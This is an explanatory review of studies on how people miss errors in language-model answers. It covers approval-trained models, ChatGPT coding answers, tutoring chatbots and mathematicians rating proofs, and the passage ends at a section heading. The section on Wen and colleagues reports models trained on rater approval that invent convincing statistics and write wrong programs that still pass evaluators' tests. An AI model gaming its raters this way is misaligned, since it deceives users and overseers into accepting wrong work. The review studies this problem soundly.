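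Evaluators rated their confidence that the answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection. For questions, a correct judgment earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. For programs, a judgment made with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, while "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with an even chance of being right would therefore earn $5 on average by choosing full confidence, compared with $2 for "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" responses, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

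### More approval without more accuracy

The table compares evaluators' judgments of each model before and after training with rewards. The error rate includes misses and false alarms. The paper calls the miss rate the "false positive rate".

| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Rise in answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
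| Questions, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' own accuracy barely rose. If we assume it didn't change at all, we can calculate that almost none of the extra approval went to right answers. Each additional accepted answer raises approval, and it also raises the evaluators' error rate if the answer is wrong or lowers it if the answer is right. Per 100 answers, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers with the task-specific reward, 8 more with the general one and 14 more for programs. They accepted about 5 fewer right answers with the task-specific reward, 1 more with the general one and the same number for programs.

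The miss rates come only from problems that both versions of a model got wrong. Each question had two options, so both versions had picked the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. Using the same problems for both versions rules out the possibility that the trained model's errors were on harder questions. The comparison is less controlled for programs, because two wrong programs can fail in different ways.

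Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% for programs, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Evaluators didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes for questions from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. So the increase in misses seems to come from rewarding what raters approve of, not from this kind of training in general.

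Two features of the question task may have made the effect larger. Three minutes isn't enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully, whereas the people who established the right answers had no time limit. The paper's summary of its training data also lists the question and options as the model's input, but not the passage. A model without the passage can't look up the answer, so inventing convincing evidence may be its easiest way to a higher reward. Users who ask a chatbot about a document normally give it the document. Neither problem is as serious in the programming task, where the miss rate also rose.

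### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the initial version's evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. For a question about open-access journals, the trained version invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

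The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The initial version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. Training on approval seems to have removed some contradictions of the kind that helped readers in Si's and Kim's experiments, without correcting the answers.

Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the initial model typically failed the first. One program passed four tests and convinced the evaluator that it was entirely correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing simple tests, which partly explains the difference. But evaluators wrote new tests during the experiment, so the model had become better at passing simple tests in general.

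The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small helper functions, so evaluators relied more on testing. The programs had fewer obvious mistakes too. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a queue the right change. Evaluators rejected the initial model's program because it looked up the banknotes of the two previous customers, even for the first person in the queue. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such visible flaw and passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote.

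### Programmers with two answers and a search engine

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, checked 517 ChatGPT answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers.

Twelve programmers, all but one of them students, then judged answers to up to eight of these questions in 20 minutes. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. For each question, participants rated ChatGPT's answer and a human-written one, shown in random order with the same formatting. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question.

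Participants missed 39.34% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, even though they also saw a second answer to each question, which should have made errors easier to notice. Four participants said they had compared the two. Someone with only a chatbot's answer might miss more. The 39.34% figure has a 95% interval of roughly 16 points either way, because participants rated only 56 of ChatGPT's answers and probably only about 35 were wrong.

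The researchers asked participants what had misled them. Seven of the twelve mentioned logical, insightful explanations and thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in answers about it. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed such a link. Two said they had trusted ChatGPT because it could write like a person.

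Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 34.82% of the time, and 77% of those answers were incorrect, compared with 62.5% of all the ChatGPT answers in the study. These figures suggest that a preference for ChatGPT's answer was no sign that the answer was right. One participant who liked how ChatGPT explained things said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

Kabir's experiment didn't include a comparable set of wrong answers written by people, so it doesn't show whether people miss more of ChatGPT's errors than of other programmers' errors.

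### When models stop declining to answer

A model can also affect how many errors people accept by attempting more questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023. They used five types of task:

- *Addition*: sums of numbers with up to 100 digits.
- *Anagrams*: jumbled words of 3 to 20 letters.
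- *Geography*: naming, for example, the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto.
- *Science*: questions from basic to graduate level.
- *Transformations*: reorganising information, such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order.

The researchers gave each problem a difficulty score from 0 to 100, meant to estimate the percentage of people who would fail at it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35. They sorted responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers refusals and replies that don't answer the question. In a separate experiment, people judged the models' outputs, and the researchers looked at how often they believed a wrong answer.

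People often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Even at the lowest levels of difficulty, the larger models with more training on instructions and feedback made some errors, and people didn't reliably spot them. A user who checked only the answers to hard questions would therefore have missed some errors on easy ones.

Early models often avoided a question, while later ones much more often gave a plausible wrong answer. The number of wrong answers people believe can therefore rise even if the answers are no more convincing. Suppose people miss 40% of wrong answers from either kind of model. If an older model gets 20 of 100 hard questions wrong and avoids 60, people will accept 8 wrong answers. If a newer one gets 40 wrong and avoids 10, they will accept 16.

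The difficulty score also measures how hard a problem is to solve, which can differ from how hard an answer is to check. The anagram "elmtweoascnednkg" scored almost 97, but anyone can confirm the answer "acknowledgements" by counting letters. Checking a claim about the largest city near a small town requires a map and population figures. Results by difficulty score therefore can't directly test the theory of Vasconcelos and of Fok and Weld, which depends on how much effort checking takes compared with solving.

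Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision "is not the solution" to these errors. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because people may catch more errors with help such as sources or clearer layouts.

Developers have since replaced the models in all three of these studies. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected anecdotal examples of similar failures from newer 2024 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but they didn't test whether people notice these failures, and those models are now out of date too. The results from 2023 and 2024 are evidence that such problems can arise, but their miss rates shouldn't be applied to current systems.

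### A score for whether a justification exposes errors

More recently, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure called *error verifiability*, which is how well a model's justification (the reasoning or explanation shown with an answer) helps a reader judge whether the answer is correct.

To calculate it, the researchers first have raters judge each answer without the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that raters accepted, wrong answers they rejected, right answers they rejected and right answers they accepted. Raters then judge answers with the justification, and the score is the average of the four groups' shares of correct judgments:

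*v* = ¼ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄)

Each group counts equally, however many answers it contains. Someone who accepts everything gets 0 in both groups of wrong answers and 1 in both groups of right answers, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect score is 1. Accepting every answer from a model that is usually right leads to high overall accuracy, but it doesn't raise this score.

The study included a small experiment with 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test in which they judged solutions and located errors. The problems came from a set of 40, at about the level of an American high school mathematics competition, with 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Each student judged eight answers without the justification and eight others with it. They had up to four minutes per problem, couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator, and earned more for accurate judgments.

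Students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each condition had 152 judgments, so the difference is only four judgments and could easily be chance. These students could evidently solve or check most of the problems themselves, so the justifications could help only a little. The paper doesn't separate their accuracy on right and wrong answers, so it gives no miss rate.

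### Stronger models and weaker raters

To compare models, Zhu and colleagues had three smaller language models judge the answers instead of people. They had found that these models' judgments agreed moderately well with the students' (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They tested seven models on 200 questions from each of five collections. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability scores. The table shows some of the results for MATH500 (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects).

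| Test and model | Accuracy | Wrong answers (approximate) | Caught, if accepted without justification | Caught, if rejected without justification | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 107 | 61.8% | 80.3% | 0.764 |
| MATH500, Qwen3 | 98.0% | 4 | 0.0% | 17.5% | 0.516 |
| MATH500, Llama 4 Maverick | 90.3% | 19 | 77.9% | 81.2% | 0.833 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 75 | 32.9% | 65.7% | 0.629 |
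| MMLU, Grok-4 | 71.6% | 57 | 7.3% | 19.8% | 0.539 |
| MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 33 | 5.2% | 27.5% | 0.563 |

Qwen3's low score on MATH500 is based on about four wrong answers, so it is weak evidence. Llama 4 Maverick is an exception to the pattern, with high accuracy and the best verifiability of all seven models on that test. The MMLU results are stronger evidence because they include more errors. When Grok-4 was wrong and raters had rejected the bare answer, they accepted it about four times in five after seeing the justification.

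However, the raters could reason in writing before judging a bare answer but had to judge a justified answer immediately. The researchers chose this combination because it best matched the students' judgments. The raters may have accepted some wrong answers because they had no chance to reason first, not because the justifications persuaded them. In the test on the 40 problems, letting the raters reason first raised their accuracy on justified answers from 84.8% to 90.8%.

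Zhu's study also followed two small models through training, so its results can be compared with Wen's. One stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. After this stage, raters caught a smaller share of wrong answers in 14 of 16 comparisons, which covered two models, four tests and the two groups of wrong answers. But they also accepted a larger share of right answers in 14 of 16, so they had mostly become more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, as people did in many of the explanation experiments.

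### Accuracy, length and style

The mistakes that a more accurate model still makes are probably on harder questions, and that alone can raise the share of its mistakes that readers miss. In an invented example, readers catch 80% of errors on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, whichever model made them. A weaker model makes 30 easy errors and 10 hard ones, so readers miss 13 out of 40, or about a third. A stronger model makes only the 10 hard errors, and readers miss 7 of them, or 70%. The miss rate more than doubles even though the stronger model's writing is no more persuasive, and readers accept 7 wrong answers instead of 13.

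Zhu's score reduces this problem by grouping answers according to whether raters judged them correctly without a justification, but questions within a group can still differ in difficulty. Wen's question task avoids it by comparing arguments for the same wrong option. But training changed the arguments' evidence, consistency and style together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Kabir's participants likewise saw ChatGPT answers that were more formal than the human ones. Across the larger sample, the ChatGPT answers were also longer, averaging 266 tokens against 214. Earlier research had found that a longer explanation can raise confidence without adding useful information.

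Researchers can separate these influences by rewriting a single answer. Park and colleagues did this for confident wording, which made people report fewer errors. Zhu and colleagues did it for length by cutting repetition from justifications while keeping every step. For all three small models they tried, this lowered verifiability by 0.06 to 0.08 on school arithmetic and had small, mixed effects on competition problems. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps didn't reliably help either. Verifiability rose on both mathematics tests when the rewrite added new information about where the model's other attempts at the problem disagreed.

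These rewriting tests again used language models as raters. Models don't get tired or lose their place on the page, so they may not benefit from the kind of layout that helped undergraduates find errors in school arithmetic.

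## Experiments in which people solve problems with an AI at hand

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers showed participants an answer and asked them to judge it or act on it. People who open a chatbot usually have a problem of their own, and nobody asks them to check the reply. Several recent experiments come closer to this situation. Participants have problems to solve and an AI to consult, and the researchers record their final answers.

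### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind before the right one. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a puzzle of the same type. A colony of bats doubles every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave. How many days does it take to fill half of the cave? An invented solution with the typical mistake might read:

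1. The colony fills the whole cave in 60 days.
2. Half of the cave takes half as long.
3. 60 ÷ 2 = 30, so it takes 30 days.

The colony doubles every day and fills the cave on day 60, so the cave is half full on day 59. Step 2 would be true if the same number of bats arrived every day, but a colony that filled half the cave on day 30 would fill all of it on day 31. A reader can refute the solution by doubling the colony once, but someone who also thought of 30 has little reason to try.

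Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Each answer came with a short rationale that participants could check. No group saw answers without a rationale, so the experiments can't show whether the rationale made errors easier or harder to catch.

In the first experiment, 121 people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people had the chatbot, and they solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those for which it was set to answer incorrectly. Both figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

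In many of those 79.8% of cases, participants would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, but participants asked for advice on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't ask, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) on those where they did. So for every 100 wrong replies, participants gave the chatbot's answer about 80 times, and in roughly 27 of those they would otherwise have been right.

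Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But the experiments recorded participants' answers without measuring how much thought went into them. A participant who worked on the bat puzzle for two minutes and still got 30 would count as surrendering if the chatbot had also said 30.

Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Chatbot users who happened to get more wrong replies were not significantly less confident.

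### Rewards, feedback and a 30-second limit

The other two experiments tested whether people treat wrong answers differently under time pressure or when given rewards and feedback. In one, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, some earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table covers only puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot. As in earlier tables, *d′* measures discrimination, and a more negative *c* means a stronger tendency to accept the chatbot's answers.

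| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Rewards and feedback made participants much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they still followed more than half of the wrong ones. Many of the explanations in earlier experiments, by contrast, mainly made people more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike. The same participants got both the rewards and the feedback, so we can't tell which mattered more. These participants also solved more of the puzzles that came without a chatbot (64.2% against 42.4%), so they probably caught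 some errors by working out the answer themselves.

Shaw and Nave also pooled the experiments. Of the times participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2%, overruled it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%.

With rewards and feedback, successful corrections rose by about 19 points, to 37.1% of wrong replies, and participants followed 57.9% of wrong replies. With the time limit, successful corrections fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, but failed corrections rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The total share of wrong replies that participants overruled therefore fell by only about 4 points. Some of the failed corrections may be timeouts, which the researchers scored as incorrect answers.

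The table gives even less reason to think that time pressure made people defer more to the AI. In the second experiment, participants followed slightly fewer wrong answers with the time limit than without it. The pooled figures imply that they followed about 80% of wrong answers under the time limit, not 72.3%. The two figures may differ because timeouts were handled differently. Either way, the time limit seems to have reduced people's ability to find the right answer more than their willingness to reject a wrong one.

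### Questions with no steps to check

A reader can refute the bat solution using only the puzzle itself. This was impossible with the questions in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so a language model trained mostly on text is likely to make something up. The model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got the answers wrong. Its replies were brief and gave no reasoning to inspect, so participants could only compare its answer with their memory or look for another source.

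The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who each got six questions and could decline to answer any of them. In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the only experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents all three comparisons together, although they come from different sets of participants.

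The number of correct answers fell by about two thirds, so some participants must have given up an answer they would have got right without the AI, rather than using it only to fill gaps in their knowledge. A few of those answers would have been lucky guesses, since a question about the colour of a uniform or a turtle has only a few plausible answers.

Money changed this behaviour only slightly. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining. In the first, people who had both the AI and money at stake got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got about 81% wrong. They lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without the AI.

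The effect also held in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically rather than on request. When no money was at stake, participants declined to answer 1% of the questions with the AI and 35% without it.

### Learners whose tutor makes mistakes

Students are often less able to catch errors than people solving a puzzle, because they are still learning what they need to know to check the answer. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study by Tiffany Li and her collaborators, who built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 learners could also use an online textbook and search engines. The researchers told them to report any problem with the chatbot's responses and paid them a small bonus for doing so. This gave them more reason to look for errors than most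 students have.

Learners nevertheless had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, but scores on the practice problems suggest that learners missed most errors. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60–66%. The study was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to this gap.

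Li, Song and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why learners miss a chatbot's errors in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. Some learners checked a response only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which works poorly for beginners. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. The paper also mentions cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains.

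Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave 252 learners twelve math problems. One group got AI-written feedback that was always right, a second got feedback that was wrong half the time, a third got feedback that was always wrong, and a fourth got none. The groups whose feedback was always right or always wrong both improved significantly, and both improved more than the group without feedback.

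Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners who received consistently wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. These learners spent more time and reported more confusion than those without feedback. Learners also rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who knew more beforehand were better at recognising faulty feedback. But these ratings don't measure how many individual errors learners noticed.

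The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is closer to real use, and the researchers report no significant improvement for it. Errors may be harder to notice when a tutor is sometimes right than when it is always wrong. The tests before and after each lesson used only two questions, so small differences between the groups may not mean much.

Neither study gives a solid estimate of how missed errors affect later test scores. A lower score isn't by itself evidence that students missed errors, because students who let a chatbot do the work may learn less even when its answers are right. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment in which Turkish high school students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly but scored 17% worse on a later test than students without it.

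### When following the AI is reasonable

Fok and Weld pointed out that following a reliable AI can be sensible even when it leads to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave likewise say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Whether following the AI was sensible in these experiments depends on how often it was right, how often people were right without it, and what they could have known about those two rates.

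Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* and a person with probability *h*, that their errors are independent, and that they disagree on a question that one of them has right. The chance that the AI is the one who is right is then

*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, *a* was about 50% and *h* was 45.8%, so the formula gives 54%. Even participants who knew the chatbot's true record would therefore have gained slightly by following it whenever they disagreed. Participants with the chatbot did do better overall, solving about 51% of the puzzles when the two kinds of reply are weighted equally. Someone who expected the chatbot to be right 95% of the time would have had a much stronger reason to follow it, since the formula then gives 96%.

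But these calculations use the average person's chance of being right, which no longer applies to someone who has checked. A participant who has counted back from day 60 to day 59 might reasonably be 99% sure. If a chatbot that is right 95% of the time disagrees, the formula gives only a 16% chance that the chatbot is right. Deferring was therefore reasonable mainly for people who hadn't checked, and checking these puzzles took little effort. Most of these people also had no bonus to gain by checking, and those who had both a bonus and feedback caught more errors. This fits the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check more when a correct answer is worth more.

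Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers in the film experiments can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. That doesn't seem to follow, since participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong. Some newer models the researchers tried often got the questions right, except for the hardest one, so a person used to such models could reasonably expect a useful answer.

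A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering made money on average only if a participant was more than 50% likely to be right. Participants who had the AI and were playing for money reported an average confidence of 73.5, so it made sense for them to answer given what they believed. Their mistake was being so confident in an answer they had no means of checking.

People might correct such beliefs as they gain experience with an AI. To test this, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants hold five conversations with a language model about questions in science, logic and probability in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Each question had two possible answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded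 people in the fifth.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48% of the time, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants could hardly judge the model's record for themselves, since students in a pilot study had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

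Jones and colleagues also found that trust usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Starting with high trust may be reasonable, but people who never learn the right answer have little chance to adjust that trust. By contrast, *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) reports a study in which people used good advice less than they could have.

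Real tutoring systems may be right far more often than the AI in any of these experiments, because the researchers deliberately set its error rate high. No More Marking discusses a trial in which an AI tutor made about one error per thousand messages, and human supervisors removed those errors. At 50 messages per lesson, an unsupervised student would see an error about once every 20 lessons. Checking every message would be a poor use of the student's time, but a student who stopped checking would probably miss the error. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether people are as quick to stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

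## Mathematicians and students rating language-model answers

To catch a mistake in a chatbot's proof, readers have to check the steps. They can't compare its answer with a known one, as they could for a puzzle, because the problem already states the conclusion. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, had people with mathematical training try to prove theorems with a language model's help and then rate each of its replies. They ran the study in April 2023 on CheckMate, a platform they had built for it. The models are long out of date, so the quality of their proofs is now mainly of historical interest, though the ways readers misjudged those proofs may be less dated.

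### Undergraduate theorems and three unnamed models

The researchers took 54 theorems from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, nine from each of six topics: linear algebra, number theory, probability theory, algebra, topology and group theory. Students might meet these theorems in a textbook or exam. One example is that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean.

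Each participant chose a topic and worked on a different theorem with each of three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4), in random order and without knowing which was which. Before starting on a theorem, they rated from 0 to 6 how confident they were of proving it without help. They could then exchange up to 20 messages with the model and ask whatever they liked. After each conversation, they rated every reply on two scales.

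| Rating | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mathematical content | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Completely incorrect or nonsensical | Very harmful |
| 2 | Multiple critical errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | At least one critical error, or multiple small ones | Unlikely to help or hurt |
| 4 | One or more minor errors, otherwise mostly correct | Somewhat helpful |
| 5 | One or two minor errors, almost entirely correct | Very helpful |
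| 6 | Completely correct | Definitely helpful |

The participants were unpaid volunteers, from undergraduates to professors. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, a Cambridge mailing list and an online forum for people who write computer-checked proofs. They collected 25 entries containing 261 exchanges between a person and a model, and published them as a dataset called MathConverse. To protect privacy, the researchers stored no identifiers, so the same person may have made more than one entry.

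### Correctness and helpfulness

The correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.83. Collins and colleagues conclude that a model must be consistently correct to be a useful assistant. However, the same person gave both ratings, as in Park's experiment, so the correlation shows only that people tended to find replies helpful when they believed them correct, whether or not they were.

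Some replies got very different ratings for correctness and helpfulness. One participant asked GPT-4 how to show that a linear transformation and its transpose have the same rank (the dimension of the column space, which is the space of possible outputs). GPT-4 replied that the two have the same column space and therefore the same rank. The ranks are equal, but the column spaces can differ. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) sends everything to the horizontal axis, while its transpose sends everything to the vertical axis. The participant rated the reply 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. The researchers explain the higher helpfulness rating by noting that the reply had the structure of a correct proof and cited a useful theorem.

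That helpfulness rating may be too high, because participants who could already prove a theorem had to rate helpfulness as if they were undergraduates seeing the theorem for the first time. An expert can ignore the false claim about column spaces and keep the outline, but an undergraduate might learn both.

In the opposite case, a participant asked GPT-4 how to find a particular polynomial, received a general guide to finding polynomials, and rated it 6 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a later paper on AI-written proofs, also treats correctness as only one part of a proof's quality.

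### Wrong proofs rated completely correct

Some participants who had rated their confidence at 3 or lower ("may be able to solve on my own") gave the top correctness rating to replies that were wrong. In the first version of their paper, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) printed several of these replies with corrections by William Hart, a number theorist on the research team.

In one, the participant had asked whether a polynomial *f* of degree *n* over Z*ₚ* can have *n* + 1 roots. Here Z*ₚ* means the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at the prime number *p*. The model correctly answered no, and its argument went roughly like this:

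1. Suppose *f* has *n* + 1 distinct roots, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ₊₁.
2. Then *g*(*x*) = (*x* − *a*₁)(*x* − *a*₂)…(*x* − *a*ₙ₊₁) is also a polynomial of degree *n*.
3. Since *g* has *n* + 1 distinct roots, it is zero everywhere on Z*ₚ*.
4. So *f* and *g* are the same polynomial, which contradicts the assumption that *f* has degree *n*.

Hart pointed out that *g* has degree *n* + 1, because it is a product of *n* + 1 factors. He also rejected step 3 and couldn't follow the argument for step 4. An example with *p* = 5 and the roots 0, 1 and 2 shows the first two problems. Here *g*(*x*) is *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), which has degree 3 rather than 2, and *g*(3) is 6, or 1 modulo 5, so *g* isn't zero everywhere. Even if *g* did have degree *n*, step 3 would be circular, because it would assume that a polynomial of degree *n* with *n* + 1 roots must be zero, which is essentially the theorem to be proved.

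A valid proof divides out the roots one at a time. Each division lowers the degree by one, so after *n* roots only a nonzero constant remains, and it has no roots.

Counting the factors in step 2 takes a few seconds and no advanced knowledge. The participant may have skipped it because the conclusion was familiar or sounded right. Most of the experiments on AI advice scored only the final answer, so they would have counted agreeing with this reply as a correct acceptance.

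Another participant asked for a proof that 1 + *a*ⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions in natural numbers when *n* and *m* are both greater than 1. The model correctly deduced that *a* must be odd, wrote it as 2*k* + 1 and expanded (2*k* + 1)ⁿ. The next step in its proof was that every term after the 1 is divisible by 4, so *a*ⁿ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Hart noted that this divisibility is obvious only from the third term on. The second term is 2*kn*, which need not be divisible by 4 when *n* is odd. For example, 3³ = 27 leaves a remainder of 3.

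The proof therefore works only for even *n*. The theorem is also true for odd *n*, but for a different reason. In that case, 1 + *a*ⁿ is divisible by an odd number greater than 1, so it can't be a power of 2. A reader who tested the claim with a few even values of *n* would have found nothing wrong.

In the third case, the model defined a Hermitian matrix as equal to its own transpose, with off-diagonal entries that are complex conjugates of each other. Hart objected that such a matrix need not equal its transpose. The definition also contradicts itself, because mirrored entries are the same in a matrix that equals its transpose, and two conjugates are the same only if they are real. Contradictions helped readers reject false claims in the experiments by Si and Kim, but a reader has to know what "transpose" and "conjugate" mean to notice this one.

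### Two theorems misstated by accident

After the study started, someone told the researchers that two of the theorems were wrong as stated. They left both in to see whether participants or models would detect the errors.

The first was Hurwitz's theorem, which says that for any irrational number *ξ* there are infinitely many fractions *p*/*q* in lowest terms that differ from *ξ* by less than 1/(√5 *q*²). The researchers had restricted *p* and *q* to positive integers when copying it, which makes it false for negative numbers such as −√2. Every positive fraction is more than 1.41 away from −√2, but the permitted difference is at most about 0.45.

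The other was "Tamref's Last Theorem", according to which the only integer solutions of *n*ˣ + *n*ʸ = *n*ᶻ have the form 2ˣ + 2ˣ = 2ˣ⁺¹. ProofWiki's own statement omitted the condition that *n* is not 0, so 0 + 0 = 0 is a counterexample.

Collins and colleagues found no significant difference in how participants behaved on these two problems. Experienced participants tended to work from the theorem as they remembered it, mentally supplying or correcting the conditions. Some typed only a theorem's name into the chat, so the model never received the faulty statement. When GPT-4 received the faulty version of Tamref's theorem, it either pointed out the solution *n* = 0 or stated that it was looking for non-trivial solutions. When given the faulty version of Hurwitz's theorem, all three models accepted the restriction to positive integers and failed to produce a good solution.

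The study had only two such problems and few participants, so it could have missed a real difference. But the explanation is plausible and may also apply to proofs. An expert who automatically corrects a theorem while reading it might do the same with a faulty step in a model's proof. That would do the expert little harm, but anyone who relied on the expert's rating could miss the error.

### What participants said about checking

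About a month later, the researchers asked some of the experienced participants what they had done when they couldn't tell whether a reply was correct. One had looked up facts and proofs so that the study wouldn't rely on their own mistakes. Another wrote, "I was also often too lazy to check the model's lengthy response."

That second participant described being misled on a problem about approximating numbers by fractions. The model had sensibly suggested continued fractions, but the standard estimate of their error was too weak for the problem. The participant asked whether a closer estimate existed, and the model supplied one. The participant realised that it was false only when going back over the conversation to rate it. The problem may well have been Hurwitz's theorem, which requires an error √5 times smaller than the usual bound of 1/*q*².

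In this case the study itself prompted the check that caught the error.

A third participant compared the task to marking homework, which is easy when everything is right or everything is wrong, but harder when valid arguments are mixed with mistakes. Long replies were especially hard to check if the mistake came near the beginning. Collins and colleagues warn readers, including teachers who mark work, against "lazy checking".

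### Three experts question GPT-4

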